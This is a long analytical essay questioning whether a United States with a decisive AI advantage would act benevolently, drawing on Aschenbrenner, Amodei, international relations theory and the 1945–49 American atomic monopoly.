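# Would a Dominant America Be Benevolent? The Premise Behind Arguments for a Decisive US AI Advantage

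## The case for an American AI lead and what it assumes about America

Some American writers on artificial intelligence (AI), including the head of a leading AI company, argue that the United States should reach the most advanced AI well before China does. Some of them expect a lead so large that no other country could resist it. They think this would turn out well for nearly everyone, because the United States is a democracy and would use its position to keep the peace and share what AI makes possible. That expectation about American behaviour is the benevolent-hegemon premise. The people who rely on it write at length about chips, power plants and espionage but fairly little about the premise itself.

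*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and stop them from catching up. A *hegemon* is a state so much stronger than the others that it can set the rules between them. A state can be a hegemon without a decisive strategic advantage. In the 1990s, the United States set many of the world's rules, but Russia could still have destroyed its cities with nuclear weapons.

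### Whether AI could give such an advantage

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would give one country a decisive strategic advantage, and people who follow the subject closely disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that it would. To illustrate the scale of the advantage, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition had 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq.

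He then expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a year would bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a two-year lead would amount to twenty years or more, about the size of the gap behind Iraq's defeat. The argument depends almost entirely on this speed-up. If AI makes military research three times faster instead of ten, the same lead amounts to six years, which is much less frightening.

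Unlike Iraq, China also has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even so. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage warheads in place, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less sure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he considers what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He worries that such AI could find submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He grants that none of this may be feasible and that nuclear deterrence may keep working, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

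Others doubt the whole chain of reasoning. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, and why discussions of AI leave out factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. A lead could also be hard to keep. Aschenbrenner himself believes that China could steal the key algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories, and that one person could pass on the essential recipe in an hour's call, so he wants the laboratories locked down. Amodei thinks a lead might last because each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the country in front may pull further away.

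His own company, Anthropic, instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The paper rejects the idea of a race that one side wins for good. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That target is about as long as the lead in Aschenbrenner's argument, and the gap Anthropic estimates today may be well short of it.

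### Aschenbrenner's deal

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should build a healthy lead, "say 2 years", before it negotiates. He calls the hope for an early safety treaty fanciful. If falling a few months behind could mean falling behind forever, each side gains enormously by cheating in secret, and each knows that the other does too. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months during the most dangerous stretch to check that it still controls its systems, which it couldn't do with a lead of two months. The rest of the lead would give it leverage to negotiate a bargain.

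Aschenbrenner proposes that once everyone can see that the United States will win decisively, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would follow common safety norms and accept a non-proliferation regime, under which they would not build superintelligence of their own. He expects them to accept because they will know that they can't win. He wants to make the offer to avoid a feverish standoff or a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western projects.

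A later chapter of the series, *The Project*, proposes two circles of partners. The inner circle is an alliance of democracies that develops superintelligence together, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the core NATO countries as candidates. They would pool talent, chips and industry, and Aschenbrenner adds that the allies would be a helpful check on how superintelligence is used. The outer circle is a broader group of countries that includes non-democracies. The United States would share the peaceful benefits with them and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses. He models both circles on the atomic diplomacy of the 1940s and after, and he hopes they would bring a broad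 coalition together under American leadership.

The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer is a problem. He expects tremendous incentives for a first strike in the early period, because a rival that fears losing for good has only a limited time to knock out the leader's data centres. The offer would come once the winner is clear, which is roughly when that time runs out. Chinese leaders considering an attack would therefore have to guess, before any offer is made, what an unbeatable United States would do with its power, and publishing the terms early would help only if Beijing believed them.

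Once the window has closed, the bargain is also lopsided. The United States can use its military strength to hold other countries to their promises, but those countries must rely on American goodwill and on the inner allies, who by then depend on the same project, to hold the United States to its own.

### Amodei's entente

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", a name he credits to a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage by securing the AI supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) while offering a share of powerful AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). As more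 countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than facing a superior foe.

Amodei thinks this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the apparent victory of liberal democracy at the fall of the Soviet Union becomes lasting. He sees some value in even a temporary advantage, but says success would take extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance carrot and stick.

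His 2026 essays keep the plan but change its tone. The January essay describes a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" that can defend itself, contain the autocracies and limit their worst uses of AI. It also ranks the actors whose use of AI worries him most, placing democracies with strong AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. By June, Amodei had set out the membership terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely with each other, deny them to adversaries, use AI to defend each other, speed up the spread of its economic benefits among themselves and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. He wants joining to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear.

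In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. This is more compatible with the entente than it may seem, since he had argued in January that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer of a few years in which they can build AI more carefully.

Aschenbrenner offers China non-interference. Amodei offers benefits to countries that support the promotion of democracy, hopes that widely available uncensored AI will help dissidents, and wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Many people, including some Chinese people, would call Amodei's plan benevolent, but the Chinese government would call it an attempt to overthrow the regime. Whether a dominant America would be benevolent therefore has to be asked separately for governments and the people they govern, since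 their answers can be opposite.

Critics see the strategy as a bid for dominance. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argued that it works against American security regardless of one's ethical preferences. A writer in the magazine *Current Affairs* mocked the January essay for sorting the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

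The American government's stated aim offers less than either plan. In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because, he said, the United States must keep its lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The aim includes no offer to the losers. The closest current policy comes to one may be the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which, as Anthropic points out, promotes the export of American AI technology. Exports spread the benefits, but buyers have to pay for them, and the United States can stop selling.

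### The argument, step by step

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows. Aschenbrenner would accept most of these lines as they stand; Amodei would soften several of them.

1. Superintelligence, or something close to it, is coming within years, and nobody can hold it off for long.
2. A country that gets there with a lead of a year or two gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. If the United States and its allies don't lead, China will.
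4. No treaty can restrain the race while its outcome is still open.
5. So the United States should win.
6. A United States with a decisive strategic advantage would keep the peace and share the benefits.
7. So an American victory makes the world safe and gives everyone a share of the gains.

Without the sixth line, the seventh no longer follows. The remaining lines establish only that the United States would be able to get its way. That is compatible with a generous peace, but equally with extorting minerals from weaker countries or keeping the best medicines for obedient friends. Whether the world is safe and shares the gains depends on how those who hold that power choose to use it.

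Neither writer really defends the sixth line; both present it as a plan. Aschenbrenner writes that "we offer a deal" and that "we should offer" to share, and Amodei writes about what the coalition "would" do. These may be good recommendations, but the conclusion depends on a prediction. Aschenbrenner also says that the government must run the project regardless of the administration, so the prediction has to hold for presidents who haven't been elected yet. He admits that anyone will find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use such power to crush opposition, and hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the country's founders instead.

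American benevolence also matters more as the lead grows. If superintelligence gives only a modest edge, other countries keep their nuclear weapons, their markets and their ability to refuse American demands, and American good intentions matter about as much as they do now. If Aschenbrenner is right that the advantage would defeat even a nuclear deterrent, only those good intentions would restrain the United States. So the more convinced someone is that the advantage would be decisive, the more evidence they should want that America would be benevolent.

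### Four claims inside the premise

"It would be benevolent" bundles together several things that could come apart.

The *restraint claim* is that the dominant state would not attack or coerce others for gain. "For gain" is hard to judge because both plans include coercion, through denying chips or enforcing a ban on other countries' superintelligence. The defenders call this protection, and it may well be. But it would also keep the enforcer dominant indefinitely, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a state was disarming its rivals for everyone's safety or its own advantage.

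The *sharing claim* is that the dominant state would give others a real share of the benefits. A state can leave its neighbours in peace without sharing its wealth. Under both plans, other countries receive benefits in exchange for compliance and can lose them.

The *trust claim* is that other states could believe the promises early enough to act on them. This can fail even if the United States intends to keep its promises. The first reactions to Amodei's September proposal to slow down are not encouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". An announcement that the United States had pulled two years ahead would presumably be received worse.

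The *accountability claim* is that citizens, courts and the legislature would still control the people who hold the power. The other three claims depend on it, because the reason to expect good behaviour from the United States in particular is that it is a democracy. If AI let a president or a small group rule without anyone else's consent, the country would still be dominant, but that reason to expect good behaviour would no longer hold. Aschenbrenner trusts institutions that have lasted for centuries to prevent this, while Amodei fears that AI could let governments get around them.

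### A weak version and a strong one

People who defend American dominance often move between a weak claim, that it would be better than dominance by a dictatorship, and a strong claim, that it would bring peace and shared benefits.

There are good reasons to accept the weak version. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection, who faces no risk of the coups or revolts that eventually ended past dictatorships. He says he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership intends and that it might behave responsibly abroad, but he would rather not take that chance. One can share that preference and still think poorly of American foreign policy.

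But the weak version compares only American and Chinese dominance, and it's also possible that nobody dominates. Take a country such as Brazil, which won't win the race. Let *U* be how well Brazil does under American dominance, *C* how well it does under Chinese dominance, and *N* how well it does if nobody dominates. The weak version says that *U* is greater than *C*. If the United States wins a race with probability *p*, the race is worth *pU* + (1 − *p*)*C* to Brazil, minus the added danger of war and of hastily built AI that escapes control. Even if *U* is greater than *C*, that total could be less than *N*.

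Both writers answer that *N* is unavailable or bad. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would break down before the race was over. Amodei wrote in January that stopping or substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", and that even a stable balance between powers could leave the world divided into blocs, some of which repress their own people so thoroughly that they have no hope of revolt. That is a serious argument against *N*, especially for those who would live in such a bloc. But it is weaker than it was in January, now that Amodei himself proposes pacing the technology, with global coordination as the last of his three steps.

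Aschenbrenner's deal needs the agreement of China's leaders, but the weak version gives them no reason to agree, since they would prefer to win. Once they have lost the means to fight, they may sign whatever Washington proposes. While they can still fight, they have a reason to hold back only if they believe the strong version.

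## Why a dominant democracy might or might not hold back

American writers made the strong version of the argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, written after the Soviet Union fell, the conservative commentators Kristol and Kagan (1996) urged Republicans to aim for "benevolent global hegemony". They wrote that most major powers preferred American leadership to the alternatives, and that allies worried more about American withdrawal than about American domination. As evidence, they wrote that in the previous six months the US Navy had helped to deter China from attacking Taiwan, American troops had been enforcing a peace agreement in the former Yugoslavia, and Washington had prevented a coup in Paraguay.

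Kagan (1998), in *The Benevolent Empire*, also pointed to the Cold War, when the United States rebuilt the economies of countries that went on to compete with it and risked nuclear destruction to protect allies an ocean away. He described this as enlightened self-interest that comes close to generosity.

The benevolence had limits, because Kristol and Kagan also wanted policies towards countries such as Iran, Cuba and China that were "ultimately intended to bring about a change of regime". In *The Present Danger*, a later restatement in The National Interest, they wrote that international norms really reflect American and West European principles, though they didn't want a crusade against every dictatorship. Seeking regime change fits the restraint claim only if replacing another country's government doesn't count as gain.

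Realists, who explain what states do mainly by how much power each has, don't expect a dominant country's good character to last. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz found nothing to suggest that democracy, trade or international institutions had led states to put international concerns above their own interests. He argued that weaker countries will worry about a dominant power even while it behaves moderately, because it may behave differently later. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne doubted that a benevolent reputation protects the United States from challenge. He described "leash-slipping", in which countries that don't expect an American attack still build up their forces so they can run an independent foreign policy.

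Kagan thought the 1990s had refuted Waltz's view, since European governments were cutting their defence budgets instead of arming against America. He was right about the facts in 1998. But more important for the restraint claim, both men thought the United States was less constrained without a serious rival. Kagan wrote that the Soviet Union had "disciplined Americans" into a generous foreign policy and that this discipline had gone. Waltz thought the absence of serious threats left Washington wide latitude. A decisive strategic advantage would leave the United States with no rival able to discipline it, so anyone who expects restraint has to explain what else would produce it.

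### Profiting from order

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so severe because the world economy had no leader. He thought Britain could no longer stabilise it and the United States could have but wouldn't. In his account, a leader buys goods that other countries can't sell elsewhere, keeps lending abroad in bad times and lends freely in a panic. Instead, the United States raised its tariffs in 1930. Other scholars turned his explanation into *hegemonic stability theory*, the view that the world economy stays open and orderly when one state is strong enough to keep it that way.

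The strongest state would maintain a stable international order because it receives so much of the benefit. A country gains from paying the whole cost of order if its own share of the benefits is worth more than that cost. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If it receives about the same share of the benefits, it should be willing to pay for order alone whenever the total benefit to all countries is more than four times the cost. For a country that receives one per cent of the benefits, the total would have to be more than a hundred times the cost, so it leaves the United States to pay.

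This gives a hegemon a reason to patrol the sea lanes, but no reason to leave other countries' property alone. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin weighed the costs and benefits of expansion in the same way, arguing that a state tries to extend its control until the next step costs as much as it brings in. On this account, past hegemons stopped where they did because going further would have cost more than it brought in. If drones did the fighting and software did the policing, the next step would cost very little, and a state following Gilpin's rule would expand further.

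The gains from expansion might shrink too. A country whose robots can make nearly anything has less reason to seize another country's factories. This is probably the best economic argument for expecting restraint. But the same abundance weakens Kindleberger's argument, because a leader that makes everything at home cares less whether foreigners can afford to buy from it. Governments also have motives other than economic gain. However rich it is, a government that fears a secret foreign AI project will want to keep inspecting other countries' data centres.

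### Tying its own hands

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a dominant state might restrain itself, drawing on the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that emerges from such a war far stronger than the others can dominate them, abandon them, or turn its advantage into a lasting order that they accept. To get that order, it joins institutions whose rules bind it too and gives weaker states a regular say in its decisions. In return, they stop resisting, and the victor no longer has to force them whenever it wants something. Ikenberry thought democracies could do this more convincingly because foreigners can watch their public debates and lobby their officials.

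A victor has reason to accept limits on its power if ruling by consent is easier than ruling by force. AI could weaken that reason by making rule by force much easier, since a government with robot soldiers and automated surveillance needs far less cooperation from the people it rules.

Superintelligence could also reduce part of *G*. Ruling by consent requires aid, market access and protection, which a country made rich by superintelligence could easily provide. But it also requires giving up some freedom to act, for example by waiting for allies to approve a strike. Wealth doesn't make that easier, and a country that can win every war gives up more by accepting a veto. So a hegemon with superintelligence might well keep providing the benefits but stop accepting limits on its actions.

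Ikenberry's victor also expects to decline, so it writes favourable rules while it is strong and hopes that they will protect it later. A state with a decisive strategic advantage expects to keep its position and has much less reason to do this. Ikenberry's mechanism therefore works better with a modest and uncertain lead, like the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, than with the overwhelming lead that Aschenbrenner expects.

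The political scientist Nuno Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the institutions Ikenberry credits with keeping the peace after the Cold War were created when it began. The United States built NATO while it faced a Soviet army in the middle of Europe and needed allies badly. When it wanted to invade Iraq in 2003, with no such rival, it failed to get United Nations Security Council approval and invaded anyway, over the objections of France and Germany. The institutions made the invasion politically harder but didn't prevent it.

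### What democracy adds

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rely heavily on the United States being a democracy. Research on the *democratic peace*, the finding that democracies almost never fight wars against each other, seems to support them. The political scientist Michael Doyle drew attention to the pattern in 1983, and Jack Levy wrote a few years later that it came as close as anything in international relations to an empirical law. Scholars still argue over borderline cases and causes, but the pattern has held up well.

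The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of democracies. Many studies have found that democracies fight non-democracies about as often as other states do, and those that find democracies more peaceful in general usually find a smaller and less reliable effect than the one between democracies. Doyle himself warned that liberal states can be reckless towards illiberal ones. The strong evidence is therefore reassuring for Japan and Germany, which would probably be inside the coalition anyway, but it is little help in predicting how the United States would treat China, Iran or Vietnam.

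Even between democracies, the evidence of restraint covers only war, which researchers usually define as fighting between states that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. The United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954 without a war in that sense. Current Affairs points out that Washington has recently threatened to take Greenland by force from Denmark, a democracy and an American ally. If Denmark gave in, researchers would record no war. Overwhelming power makes this outcome more likely, because the weaker side has less reason to fight.

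Several mechanisms might make democracies cautious, and AI would weaken most of them. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens hesitate to start wars because they have to fight and pay for them. By 1996, Kristol and Kagan were already complaining that American soldiers served as "a kind of foreign legion" for a public that took little interest in what they did. The political scientist John Mueller found that public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. If robots did the fighting, casualties might stay too low to reduce support much. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley went further, arguing that voters become more willing to use force when their country fights with expensive equipment, because the rich pay most of the cost.

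Others argue that democracies have a good military record because elected leaders, fearing that voters will punish them for a defeat, start only wars they expect to win. This fear would not restrain a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, who would expect to win any war.

Voters can also object to a war because they think it is wrong, whether or not it harms them. Many Americans have done so, and AI wouldn't necessarily change that. But these objections have to work through elections, courts and the legislature, so this reason to expect restraint depends on the government remaining accountable.

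### American wars after 1989

To test the common view that a world with only one great power is peaceful, Monteiro started from the wars between states listed in the Correlates of War dataset. He counted four after 1989 that involved American forces: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003 to 2010. By his count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. To compare periods, he used "great power years", in which a year with six great powers counts as six.

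| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |

William Wohlforth (2012), whose work Monteiro was criticising, replied that the same two decades were the most peaceful period since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, judging by the number of wars, the number of people killed and the chance that any given state is at war. Monteiro's measure, he wrote, was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He also noted that both conflicts soon stopped being wars between states, as the governments fell, new ones took over, and American troops stayed to fight insurgents.

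The 59 per cent figure depends heavily on how one treats long occupations. If Afghanistan and Iraq each count for only the year of the invasion, the United States was at war in 4 of 22 years, or 18 per cent, the same as in the period with several great powers. The Cold War figure of 16 per cent may also be too low. Korea (1950 to 1953) and the American war in Vietnam (1965 to 1973) account for 13 of its 14 war years, so Monteiro can't have included the Soviet Union's decade in Afghanistan. Ten more years would raise the figure to about 27 per cent.

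The number of wars is harder to explain away. The United States entered four wars in 22 years, a rate of about 18 per cent a year, against 3 or 4 per cent for each great power in the earlier periods. Four is a tiny sample, but it gives no sign that the country became more reluctant to fight after its rival disappeared. Monteiro adds that this should puzzle anyone who thinks democracies settle disputes peacefully or fight shorter wars.

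Wohlforth and Monteiro are partly answering different questions. Wohlforth mostly asks whether the world was peaceful. By most measures it was, although he was writing a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The restraint claim depends instead on whether the strongest state was peaceful. But not all of America's wars are evidence of domination. The 1991 war drove Iraqi invaders out of Kuwait with United Nations approval, and whatever one thinks of the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, the United States didn't do it to get rich.

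Monteiro's explanation works even if America isn't greedy. A country that can't deter the United States, and has no other great power to protect it, depends on American goodwill. It can't be sure this will last, so it tries to arm itself, ideally with nuclear weapons. The United States sees the weapons programme as a threat and demands that it stop. The weaker country may refuse, because giving in would certainly leave it exposed while holding out might work, and the result can be a preventive war. After the 1991 war, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Iraq no longer had a patron and that none of this would have happened if the Soviets had still been one.

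Monteiro distinguishes minor powers, which are open to American attack, from major powers, which can deter it because they have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat. The major powers include every other country with nuclear weapons, and none of the four wars was against one of them. A decisive strategic advantage of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would erase the distinction, leaving Russia and China as open to attack as Iraq was, and they would foresee this. Monteiro says his theory stops applying once one state can control how all the others behave abroad, so it can't be used to predict whether a completed American victory would be peaceful. It does apply to the years before that, when a state such as China would have both the motive and the means to resist.

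### Why people might leave power unused

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. He gave several reasons why a human organisation might not, even where an AI would.

People don't value resources without limit. A state usually won't risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold, although a machine that cared only about the average amount of territory would be indifferent, because the bet leaves that average unchanged. People also follow rules that don't maximise anything. They may settle for what is good enough, think some acts are wrong whatever the results, or act out a role they believe in. They are often confused, and revolutions tend to disappoint those who start them, which makes people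 hesitate before doing something unprecedented that they can't undo.

Bostrom also argues that a takeover could endanger the people who carry it out. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, nothing stops thirty-five of the sixty from later shutting out the other twenty-five. Each member therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. A takeover also does moral, human and economic harm. Bostrom thought this harm would have been almost unthinkably large if the United States had tried to conquer the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

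He saw that technology could remove this last obstacle. A country that could disarm everyone else at the press of a button, with nobody hurt, would find a first strike far more tempting. He even doubted there would be a convincing moral objection if the leading country used its advantage to set up a fair and representative world government by persuasion. This suggests good intentions could make people more willing to use the advantage.

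Better technology weakens the other practical reasons for restraint too. Leaders who wouldn't risk a takeover that might fail may attempt one they are sure will succeed. AI advisers could make leaders less confused, or at least feel less confused, and a takeover that needs fewer people has fewer partners to betray each other. The reasons that depend least on technology are about character. An American president might refuse to conquer anyone because that isn't what Americans do. This is a real source of restraint, but it depends on who is president, and the advantage would outlast any one president.

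Suppose, for illustration, that each four-year term has a 5 per cent chance of producing a president who would use the advantage for conquest or extortion. Over ten terms, the chance of at least one such president is about 40 per cent. Elections help if the next president can undo the damage, but some uses of a decisive advantage are irreversible. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on the wisdom of the American founders, but The American Conservative notes that they so feared unchecked power, even in the hands of elected Americans, that they built the constitution around dividing it.

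### The kind master

Even if every president held back, the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still object to American dominance. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. He gives the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still has to watch his moods and avoid annoying him, because how the slave is treated depends on the master staying kind.

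If the United States had a decisive advantage, it might never threaten Brazil. But Brazil's diplomats would still have to consider Washington's reaction before every vote at the United Nations, and its government would have no remedy if Washington changed its mind. By Pettit's definition, Brazilians would be unfree even if the United States held back for a century.

The best reply is that Pettit asks for something nobody has ever had. New Zealand couldn't stop an American attack today, but most people don't think this makes New Zealanders unfree. The philosopher Thomas Simpson similarly argued in 2017 that any large enough group of people could gang up on anyone, so if the mere ability to interfere takes away freedom, nobody is ever free. Other critics, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is and how much it would prevent people from doing.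 On that view, a master who is almost certain to stay kind takes away very little freedom.

This seems right as an answer to the claim that unused power is always domination. But whether America dominates Brazil then depends on how likely it is to interfere, and Brazil has no good way of estimating that. America is also more likely to hold back when interfering would hurt it. If Washington bullies Brazil today, it loses trade, makes its allies nervous and gives China more influence in Latin America. With a decisive advantage, it would have much less to lose. Pettit's remedy is to give the people affected by power some means of contesting it, which for a dominant America would mean letting foreigners block some of its decisions.

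### "Compared with whom?"

Kagan responded to complaints about American arrogance by conceding that Americans could be selfish and clumsy, and then asking, "compared with whom?" He didn't believe that France, China, Germany, Japan or Russia would use America's power better, and he thought that even the British had been worse. He also didn't want a balance among several powers because, he wrote, that arrangement had produced wars in almost every decade of the eighteenth century.

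People now make the same comparison about AI, usually with China alone. A forum thread, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asks whether the Chinese Communist Party would be a worse owner of human-level AI than the US government. Those who prefer the United States point to its courts, its press, the repression in Xinjiang and the chance to vote a government out while AI is still developing. Others expect China to spread the wealth from AI more evenly. One participant objects that people rarely face a choice between American and Chinese AI. More often, the participant argues, they are choosing whether the Chinese system arrives six to twelve months after the American one or three to six months after it.

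Current Affairs argues that the comparison uses the wrong test. It says foreigners should worry about whether a country is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic, because autocracy concerns how a country treats its own people. On aggression, the magazine argues, the United States does far worse. It cites the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 2001, killings of suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

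That is a serious list, but it compares countries with very different amounts of power. China has had far fewer opportunities to use force around the world, so its better record abroad may reflect restraint or only weakness. For the same reason, American history may not show what the United States would do with a decisive advantage.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes several fears behind the claim that China mustn't win. One is that China would overthrow Western governments, which he considers unfounded. Another is that Chinese prestige would lead much of the world to copy China's system. A third is that China would make its own regime impossible to overthrow, whereas an American victory would let the United States replace it. People with this third fear favor an American victory partly because they expect the United States to interfere with China's government. That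 may be humane, given how the Party treats dissidents, but they can't also promise Beijing that the United States would hold back.

The "better than the alternative" defence may well succeed on its own terms. If a dominant America had a 20 per cent chance of seriously abusing its position and a dominant China had a 50 per cent chance, anyone forced to choose should prefer America. The weak version of the premise would then be true, but the strong version would still have a one in five chance of failing, and nobody could correct the abuse. Most of Kagan's evidence can't show that the real risk is smaller, because it comes from years when a rival could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons. The exception is the four years after July 1945, when no other country had the bomb. Kagan counts that period in America's favour because Americans could have sought a world empire and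 chose not to.

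## The American atomic monopoly and the decision not to attack

On 27 October 1945, eight weeks after Japan's surrender, President Harry Truman asked the world to trust the United States with the atomic bomb. In a Navy Day speech in New York, quoted in Time, he said that American possession of the bomb was "no threat to any nation". Americans regarded it as "a sacred trust", he said, and thoughtful people everywhere knew that the country would honour that trust because Americans loved peace.

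This early version of the benevolent-hegemon premise came near the start of the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Truman also attached some limits, which appear in the full text in Lex Anteinternet's *Saturday, October 27, 1945. Navy Day* (2025). The United States did not want "one inch of territory" apart from the bases it needed for its own protection. It would discuss exchanging basic science with Britain, Canada and later other countries, but not how to make the bomb. As evidence of good faith, Truman offered his country's record in two world wars and its love of peace. The four years of restraint that Kagan could later cite had not yet happened.

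### How strong the monopoly was

How much credit the United States deserves for not attacking depends partly on what an attack would have achieved. In the autumn of 1945, an attack would have achieved very little, because the country had almost no bombs. The official count, in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, starts at two. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that tracks nuclear arsenals, gives higher figures.

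| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (NRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

All the American bombs of 1949 together had less than a third of the yield of the largest hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954. The two series of stockpile figures probably differ partly because the early bombs were stored as separate parts, so the total depends on which parts one counts. In the spring of 1947 the country probably had enough parts for seven bombs, and it had not fully assembled any.

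Even Truman didn't know how few bombs there were until that year. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) cites a witness who recalled that the president "looked grim and gray" when he found out. Military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, a number the United States didn't reach until 1951 by either count. The public knew even less. In a 1949 speech that the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

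The armed forces also had few ways to deliver the bombs. Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber arm, had 22 aircraft able to carry atomic weapons in 1947, according to Battle. The bombs were bulky copies of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. By January 1949, the command had more than 120 suitable aircraft and six assembly teams, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Norris, Cochran and Arkin record that the first mass-produced bomb went into production that March. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb five months later.

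American planners were meanwhile working out how to fight the Soviet Union. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the army historian Gentile (2000) traces their plans from 1946. The first, Pincher, combined atomic bombing from bases in Britain, Egypt and India with a naval blockade and preparations for an invasion. Later planners had fewer troops and relied more heavily on the bomb. The planners all focused more on winning a war than on deterring one. By the end of 1948 the current plan, Trojan, called for bombers to attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. Trojan assumed that Soviet aggression had forced the war on the United States, but the bombers could have flown the same missions without any such aggression.

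The Trojan war plan required 133 bombs. By either count, the United States had fewer than that in 1948 and more in 1949, so it could have carried out the plan only in roughly the last year of its monopoly.

In May 1949 a committee of army, navy and air force officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the attack. Their study, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, is usually called the Harmon report. The committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity and to damage oil refining especially badly. It estimated that up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities would die and another 4 million would be injured.

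The committee thought the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". For most Soviet people, it would confirm what their government had said about foreigners and increase their will to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as it ran short of fuel and equipment. The industrial damage wouldn't be permanent. The Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering, so the committee had good reason to doubt that a tenth as many deaths would make it surrender to America.

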